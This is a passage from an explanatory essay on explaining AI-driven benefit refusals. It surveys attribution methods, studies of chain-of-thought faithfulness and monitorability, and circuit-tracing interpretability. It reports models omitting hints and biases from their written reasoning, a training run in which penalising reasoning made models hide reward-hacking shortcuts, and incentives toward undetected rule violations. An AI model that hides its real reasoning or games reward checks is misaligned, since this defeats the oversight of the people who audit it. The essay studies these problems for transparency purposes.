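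Górski's alternative is for a lender to justify its decision as a judge would. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant legal provisions and an argument that leads from one to the other, not to describe which neurons fired or what mood she was in while she considered the case. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report what the expert decided, and Górski would expect the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

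This would help the woman more than a list of SHAP shares. She could compare the stated criteria with her own circumstances and say where the office went wrong. The danger is that an office can write a plausible justification for a decision the model made on other grounds. EU and US law both require the reasons that were actually applied, so a justification can't replace an explanation of the model. It works best where an official tests the result against the written reasons and changes the result if the reasons don't support it.

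*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) starts from the more conventional view that explanation methods can help with compliance. It matches each method's properties to the Act's requirements and ranks the methods by their potential to meet them. It does not cover how an organisation presents the result to the people affected, which is where Górski sees most of the failure.

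### When the input is a file and the model writes text

So far, the inputs have been separate facts and the output has been a score. A frontier model might instead read the woman's whole file and write a recommendation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports proposals to explain a single output of such a model partly with SHAP-style shares. In principle, the office can still use all three methods, but each becomes harder to run and interpret.

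An explanation method first needs a number to explain. The obvious choice is the probability that the model writes "refuse", but not every provider reveals this. The office could instead run the same file 100 times and count the refusals. If the true refusal rate were 50%, the measured rate would typically be off by about five percentage points, enough to hide the effect of a minor detail.

The office must then decide what counts as an input. A 3,000-word file has far too many combinations of words to try. If the office treats each of 12 documents as one input, there are only 4,096 combinations, but at 100 runs each, an exact calculation for one applicant would take 409,600 runs. Sampling would require fewer runs but add more uncertainty. Treating each document as one input might also show that the caseworker's note mattered without showing which sentence did.

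Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. If the software deletes "no longer" from "she is no longer behind with her rent", the sentence means the opposite. If it deletes a whole bank letter, the model may react to the letter's absence rather than to the loss of the information in it. The altered files can look quite unlike real ones, which is the weakness Slack and colleagues exploited.

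Real files may also contain the same damaging fact twice, for example in the caseworker's note and in a letter from the landlord. If either is enough for a refusal, the office can delete each one on its own, see no change, and wrongly conclude that neither matters. This is the same problem as with rule A. The office would have to remove both together, and it may not know which passages state the same fact.

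Counterfactuals remain the easiest to check, since the office can edit the file and rerun the model. But there are endless ways to edit a text, and adding a single word, such as "not", can reverse its meaning. The search could also find an edit that should make no difference. For example, the model might grant the application once the note calls the applicant "Ms" instead of "Mrs". That would be useless to her as advice, but it could help her lawyer challenge the decision.

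Even a reliable attribution would only show which passages affected the result. The office might learn that the note changed the decision, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of hidden savings, misread a date, or confused her with her sister.

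## A language model's written reasoning as an explanation

A frontier model will usually write out some reasoning before it recommends a refusal. It might state that the woman has 640 euros left after rent, add up her arrears, comment on the caseworker's note and then reach a conclusion. Attribution methods can at best show that the note mattered. The written reasoning seems to show how the model interpreted the note, in plain language and with little extra work. The office can rely on this reasoning as an explanation only to the extent that it matches what produced the refusal.

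### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, because its network has a fixed number of layers. It can do longer calculations by writing down intermediate results. For example, if it writes that the arrears for January to March come to 410 euros, it can use that figure when it adds April's.

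Early models wrote out their reasoning mainly when users asked them to think step by step. Developers now train models to do so with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the final answers, and training adjusts the learned numbers so that texts leading to correct answers become more likely. In the basic version, the reward depends only on the answer and not on whether the text describes the calculation inside the network, so any faithfulness is a by-product of training.

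The office could instead wait for the decision and then ask the model to justify it. The justification might look much like reasoning written before the answer, but only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the decision. The model needs only the file and the decision to write a justification, so it could justify somebody else's decision equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about system components that learn to write sensible reasons applies here too.

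### When the model needs the text

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model could not have reached its answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. Suppose the woman's arrears built up over 14 months of part-payments, and the model can total them only by writing down each subtotal. The model then very likely used the subtotals it wrote.

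Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same with half the text missing, it didn't depend on that half. Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and found that the answer depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites later work that calls some reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after its answer is settled.

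Most of what a benefits office asks of a model is easy by this standard. A model can compare 640 euros with a limit without writing anything down. Frontier models are also getting much better at solving hard problems this way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

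The institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, attribute part of the change to better text prediction and changes in network design, both of which improve models' reasoning without written steps. They expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent.

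Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may omit some of what influenced the answer. The model might have to write down 14 subtotals to calculate the arrears, but it might also be influenced by the tone of the woman's application, which requires no written steps. Correct subtotals would then make the written reasoning look more complete than it was.

### Planting a hint

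To find out whether reasoning omits something important, researchers need to know in advance what influenced the answer. The standard method is to supply the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint is the likely cause. They then read the reasoning and count how often it mentions the hint:

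mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

A high rate doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. A low rate does show that important causes can go missing.

Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for choosing A. Across 13 reasoning tasks, prompt changes of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned what had influenced the answer.

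Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that did have such training. They added six kinds of hint to general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is a poor guide to quality. Models that learned during training to exploit flaws in the software that scored their answers mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

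*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) has since found a wider range by repeating the six-hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs on 498 questions, the mention rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

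These percentages depend partly on how the answers are classified. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large for the classification method to explain. An office choosing a model has good reason to ask for the model's results on such a test.

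### Influences hidden in a file

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to the office's work with benefits files than a quiz with hints is. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models about contested topics and included evidence of the user's own leanings, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material that the model received from a software tool, and it could be a plain summary or raw material such as emails and personal notes.

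They counted how often an answer followed the user's leaning although the reasoning did not mention any decision to tailor it:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the leaning × (1 − mention rate)

If half the answers follow the leaning and the reasoning mentions this in 40% of those, silent influence is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers. On all 15 models, silent influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. It was also usually higher with raw material than with a summary. A caseworker's note in a file that software retrieves for the model is raw material from a tool, the least favourable combination. The comparison isn't exact, since the experiment concerned the user's opinions rather than facts about an applicant.

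Gema and colleagues instructed the models to cite the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. With this instruction, the gap between the two routes narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because silent influence rose for information in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

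Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked at decisions much like the hardship grant. They gave seven models, most of them from 2025, thousands of job, loan and university applications. A second model proposed features that might matter, and software produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature. The researchers reported a feature if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For loans, they found:

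| Feature that made approval more likely | Models affected | Increase in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the refusal, but judged in the approval that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either text would pass as a sensible explanation. When religion changed a decision, the written reasoning mentioned it in only 12.4% of cases.

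Other differences that the software introduced could partly explain the direction of these effects, and some of the features might be legitimate criteria. The effects are also small for any one applicant. But in 10,000 loan applications, 3.7 percentage points amounts to 370 decisions, and applicants could not tell whether theirs was among them.

Models also differ in how much their written reasoning discloses. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. This makes Grok's reasoning more useful to an auditor, though it might worry a lawyer more.

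### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee AI, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Google has since provided an example of how easily this method can fail.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

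During training with a penalty that reached the model's reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

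Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Lawmakers could unintentionally recreate the problem. If a regulator approved benefit systems only when their written reasoning never mentioned religion or family background, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model until such references disappeared. The reasoning would then pass inspection, but those factors could still influence decisions in ways that are harder to find. An explainability mandate should therefore not reward reasoning for reading well, and inspectors should penalise a provider when an improper factor affects decisions, not merely because its model's reasoning openly mentions one.

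Leaving the written reasoning ungraded doesn't make it honest either. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers a model that earns a reward for completing a task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose breaking the rule gains 10 points, the penalty is 50, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The average penalty is 5 points, so breaking the rule still gains the model 5 points on average. Training will therefore favour reasoning that leads to the violation, including reasoning that explains the rule away, even though the reasoning itself isn't graded.

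### What the applicant gets to read

Most of these tests used the full reasoning, which an office or applicant may never see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4 a few months later. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. Software that connects to a provider's model may receive no reasoning unless the office requests a summary. An office that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep all of the reasoning.

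Providers hide a model's full reasoning partly because competitors can use it to train their own models. Hiding it also reduces the pressure to make it presentable, which, given Google's experience, may help keep it informative. But the office then has a summary that it can't compare with the original.

The final answer that people read can omit much of what is in the model's written reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a refusal letter based on the answer alone would omit many influences that the model had already written down.

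The office might also have the model draft the letter after a caseworker has made the decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) examined whether explanations of this kind treat people equally. Veldanda gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each stating a decision for the model to explain. Veldanda then changed a personal attribute, usually by changing the name, and compared the two explanations on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and how tentative the wording was.

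All eight measures showed statistically significant differences, but the test can't separate unequal treatment from ordinary variation. Veldanda measured the size of each difference regardless of direction and tested whether it was typically above zero. Two explanations of the same decision will almost always differ somewhat, even if the scenario changes from one Christian man's name to another's, and the test didn't compare the measured differences with that ordinary variation.

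The directional results are more informative. Women received explanations that were on average 17 words longer than men's and gave more distinct reasons. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. There was no significant difference by race or age. Four of the 25 directional comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

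That is modest evidence, but the possibility matters for the duty to explain because one applicant might get a paragraph she can contest while another with the same right to reasons gets a sentence. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another in the same scenario. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or style. A fixed template for the letter would probably do more.

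### Whether officials do any better

One reply is that people are no better. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose thinking is often just as opaque. When we ask an official for reasons, we expect her to explain her beliefs and aims, not what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations at a similar level should usually be enough for machines.

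People can also fail a version of the hint test. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Similarly, a caseworker may refuse more applications before lunch without realizing it, and her letters would cite income and arrears rather than the time of day.

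This is a good answer to anyone who wants a model to account for every internal step. It is less effective against the legal duties, which require far less detail. American lenders have to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the CJEU requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Humans would also find those rules demanding, but that doesn't make a false reason from software acceptable. If officials' reasons are unreliable, that may be an argument for checking both their reasons and the software's.

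A model's preferences can also affect more people than a caseworker's. If one caseworker dislikes informal writing, this affects only the files on her desk, and a colleague may have the opposite preference. If every office in the country uses the same model, the same preference affects every applicant, and appealing to another office won't help if it runs the appeal through that model.

An official can answer questions about her decision, under oath if necessary, and may lose her job for lying. Asking a model the same questions only produces more text, which may not faithfully describe how it reached its decision. But an office can test a model in a way it can't test a caseworker, by removing one note from the file and having the model decide again a hundred times with no memory of its earlier decisions. It is reasonable to expect more from a model because it is so much easier to test. The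 higher standard could also work in the model's favour, since an office that ran such tests might know more about why its model refuses people than it has ever known about why its staff do.

### Reading the reasoning in the grant case

Suppose the model's reasoning about the woman's file includes the sentence "the note suggests undeclared savings". Even if the rest of the reasoning is unreliable, this sentence is useful because the caseworker can check the note, find that it mentions a savings account belonging to the woman's sister, and correct the mistake before any letter goes out. The sentence doesn't prove that the note decided the case.

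If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the office learns much less. Suppose the note causes one refusal in ten, and the model never cites it in the others. Before anyone reads the reasoning, there is a 10% chance that the note decided the woman's case. If the model mentions the note in 40% of the refusals it causes, which is near the bottom of Young's range, reasoning that omits it lowers that chance only to about 6%. If the rate is 90%, near the top, the chance falls to about 1%. The same text is therefore weak evidence from one model and fairly strong evidence from another, and a caseworker can't tell which by reading it.

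The office also can't assume that a rate measured on quiz questions will hold for notes in its own files. Gema and colleagues' results suggest the rate would be lower there. The office could copy their method by adding harmless invented notes to old applications and counting how often the reasoning mentions the notes that change the result. Evidence from inside the network may also reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out.

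The arithmetic in the reasoning is more useful. If the model wrote that 14 part-payments left 1,120 euros in arrears, the caseworker can check the sum herself without having to trust that the text is faithful. She can then give the woman a figure in the letter to check against her bank statements, but she can't promise her that the figure was the reason for the refusal.

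## Tracing the computation inside a language model

The benefits office can delete the caseworker's note and rerun the model to learn whether the note affected the output, but this doesn't show how the model interpreted it. The model's written reasoning might explain this, but it can also omit what actually influenced the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the answer in the network's internal calculations.

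### Activations and concept directions

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. Activations depend on the text, unlike the numbers the model learned in training, which stay fixed afterward. A layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, which lets the model connect "she" with a name three pages earlier. The MLP then processes the information at each token using thousands of units called neurons.

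Researchers who tried to interpret activations by working out what each neuron responds to often found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a particular pattern across many neurons, called a direction.

Suppose a tiny layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could use these directions:

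debt = (1, 0)  child = (−0.5, 0.87)  savings = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a concept's direction and adding the results gives a score for how strongly that concept is present. If the text is only about debt, the activations are (1, 0). Debt scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If the text is about debt and a child, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts score only about 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few concepts are present at once. Each concept's meaning belongs to its direction rather than to either neuron by itself.

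### Splitting activations into features

Researchers don't know a real model's directions in advance, so they train a second network to find them. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations x into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version. A larger λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes x̂ less accurate. Training doesn't name the features, so a researcher or another language model labels a feature, for example as "Texas", based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

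A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts are present, but not how one leads to another. A transcoder is better suited to that because it imitates a step of the calculation: it takes the input to an MLP and predicts the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained it to minimise:

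Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × s × a)

The first sum runs over the layers and compares each MLP's real output y with the prediction ŷ. The second runs over the features, where a is how active a feature is, s is the size of its output weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features.

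The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the copy left out a good part of what the MLPs did.

### From features to an attribution graph

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" built from labelled parts. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time on prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

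To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes", and hold attention at the values it had in the original run. The output now matches the original exactly for that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, which links the words of the prompt, the active features and the error nodes to the possible next tokens. The strength of each link is:

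A = a × w

Here a is the activity of the first feature, and w is the weight of its connection to the second. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "state" feature and an error node, which nobody can interpret, each contribute 0.5, the "Texas" feature's total input is 3. Two-thirds of that input comes from "Dallas" and one-sixth from the error node.

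Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Software prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers merge features with related meanings into groups.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence.

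In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The "Dallas" features also link directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

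That last result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state. In the hardship grant case, if a trace linked the note to features for concealed money, researchers could similarly suppress those features and see whether the model still refused. Deleting one passage may change nothing if another states the same fact. Suppressing a feature that both passages activate might still work, because it would test them together.

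### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody has measured the rate for benefit files, but it may be lower because those files are longer and messier than a sentence about Dallas.

Error nodes account for part of the gap. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, features alone connected 61% of the influence on the output to the words of the prompt. The other 39% came from error nodes, which have no inputs to trace. When the researchers deliberately garbled the spelling in a request, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Garbled words in a badly scanned bank letter might have the same effect.

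The original method also doesn't explain attention. Given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. In the grant case, a graph would similarly fail to show why the model picked out one note from a 3,000-word file.

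*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee et al., 2025) built on this work in a study of 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The results are preliminary, but they show that researchers can find and test a specific cause in a commercial model.

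The graphs normally include only active features, but a feature's absence can also decide the outcome, which is a problem especially when explaining refusals. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names switch off. To explain why it invents facts about someone, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. A grant refusal could likewise happen because a feature for hardship never became active. Researchers can look for such features by comparing the refused file with a similar one that the model approves, if they can find one.

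The causal tests are also coarse. Researchers usually suppress whole groups of features, try the intervention at several layers, and use the layer with the largest effect. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but opposing counsel in a court case would want to know what happened at the other layers.

### The time each trace takes

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Each graph explains a single token. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it refuses the woman, a complete account of that decision would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours at that rate, or about one to two years of full-time work.

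An investigator could trace only the tokens that matter most. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected parts of a model's written reasoning. But a trace of the word "refuse" may lead mainly to a sentence the model has just written, such as "the note suggests undeclared savings". Explaining that sentence would require more traces.

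Patel, Zhang and Hu automated the grouping of features. The language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature from sample texts and sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one, so 2,000 graphs would cost between $100 and $1,200. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the software found the intermediate step 97 times. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

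In those tests, however, the researchers knew which step to look for. When they used the method to explore 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, software shortlisted ten, and the researchers found two interesting. Patel and colleagues tested only Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and the labels were too coarse to capture how it did arithmetic. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the tracing and the description, but says that scaling to more examples and larger models is necessary for practical use.

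### The dispute over neurons in late 2026

Much of this difficulty comes from studying a replacement instead of the model itself. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the replacement is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

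Preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata explains many mixtures that seem odd by proposing that the neuron began with one idea and expanded to a neighbouring one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

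The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

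*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

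If these findings hold up, an investigator could trace the original network without having to check whether a transcoder works the same way. But even if each neuron is readable, there can be too many for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one label per second, reading the labels of the neurons the largest model needs for a single token would take about 79 hours.

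That figure covers all the neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions, and far fewer may matter for any one word. It is still a reason not to assume that larger models will be easier to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with secret designs. Size alone may not be the obstacle, since Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters.

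### Weak results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers, trained directly on activations, at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from the most ambitious goal of this research, reverse-engineering whole models, and towards specific problems on which it could measure progress.

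Neurons have a similar weakness when used to detect harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that they usually did this less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped auditors find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

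Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its priorities from fully understanding networks to monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. The team has investigated a few serious, real incidents, including cases where Claude attacked computer systems, but this is quite different from producing a trace for every answer.

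Some newer tools are simpler than a full trace. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. An office able to use it might learn that the model represented "dishonesty" while reading the woman's file. The office would then need a causal test to find out whether that concept affected the refusal.

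### What a legal explanation would need

To base the woman's explanation on a trace, someone would need access to the model's weights (its learned numbers), a trace of the decision in her case, a test showing that the trace describes real causes, and a translation of the trace into reasons she can contest. Which of these are available depends on who is doing the work.

| Requirement | Developer with its own model | Outsider with an open-weight model | Office renting a closed model |
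|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace of the decision | Possible for selected outputs | Possible where suitable tools exist | No |
| Causal test | Shown on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Shown on Gemma-2-2B | Only by changing the input |
| Reasons a person can contest | No established method | No established method | Not from a trace |

Outsiders can use *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that draws the graphs and lets users change features to test them. It works only with models that already have trained transcoders. Tracing neurons directly would not require transcoders, and Patel and colleagues also ran their grouping method on Gemma's raw neurons. An office that chose an open-weight model could therefore investigate a refusal in ways that an office renting a closed frontier model cannot, though its model might be less capable.

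Translation is the least developed step. Suppose a validated trace shows that the note activated a feature labelled "concealment", which promoted the word "refuse". The label is somebody's interpretation of sample texts. If the feature actually responds to any mention of a relative's bank account, a letter accusing the woman of concealment would be wrong, and she would appeal on the wrong grounds. Such mistakes happen even in arithmetic, where researchers can check every input. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

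To give a legal reason, the letter would need more than a correct label. It would have to identify the sentence in the note, state what the office concluded from it, and name the rule that counts undeclared savings against an applicant. The woman could then reply that the account belongs to her sister. The graph contains no rule about savings and can't show whether the office was entitled to apply one.

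### Whether circuit tracing satisfies transparency law

The law firm Michalsons tells clients that circuit tracing helps meet the transparency requirements of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and the UK's Data Protection Act by letting organisations visualise an AI system's "exact pathways". The firm concedes that the work is labour-intensive and needs specialised skills.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses to test, so the research doesn't support the word "exact". The GDPR requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data. A graph of a replacement model can't establish these without testing, and even after testing it usually establishes only part of them.

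The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a detailed description of every step is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A graph with thousands of links is such a description, even if it is complete and perfectly faithful. A court's expert could find the graph useful as evidence, but the woman would still need a letter in plain language.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Clear instructions and well-documented limitations may do much to meet this requirement, and the article doesn't require a map of the network. Michalsons therefore also reads too much into the article when it says that systems must be transparent enough to trace how they produce outputs. The article doesn't apply to the systems listed in Annex III until December 2027.

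Tracing is more realistic in a dispute over a single refusal. If the woman's lawyer suspects the model misread the note, a court could ask the developer to test that one hypothesis by suppressing the relevant features and running her file again. This would take a specialist hours or days instead of a year, and the developer would have to disclose failed tests as well as successful ones.

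## What mathematics rules out

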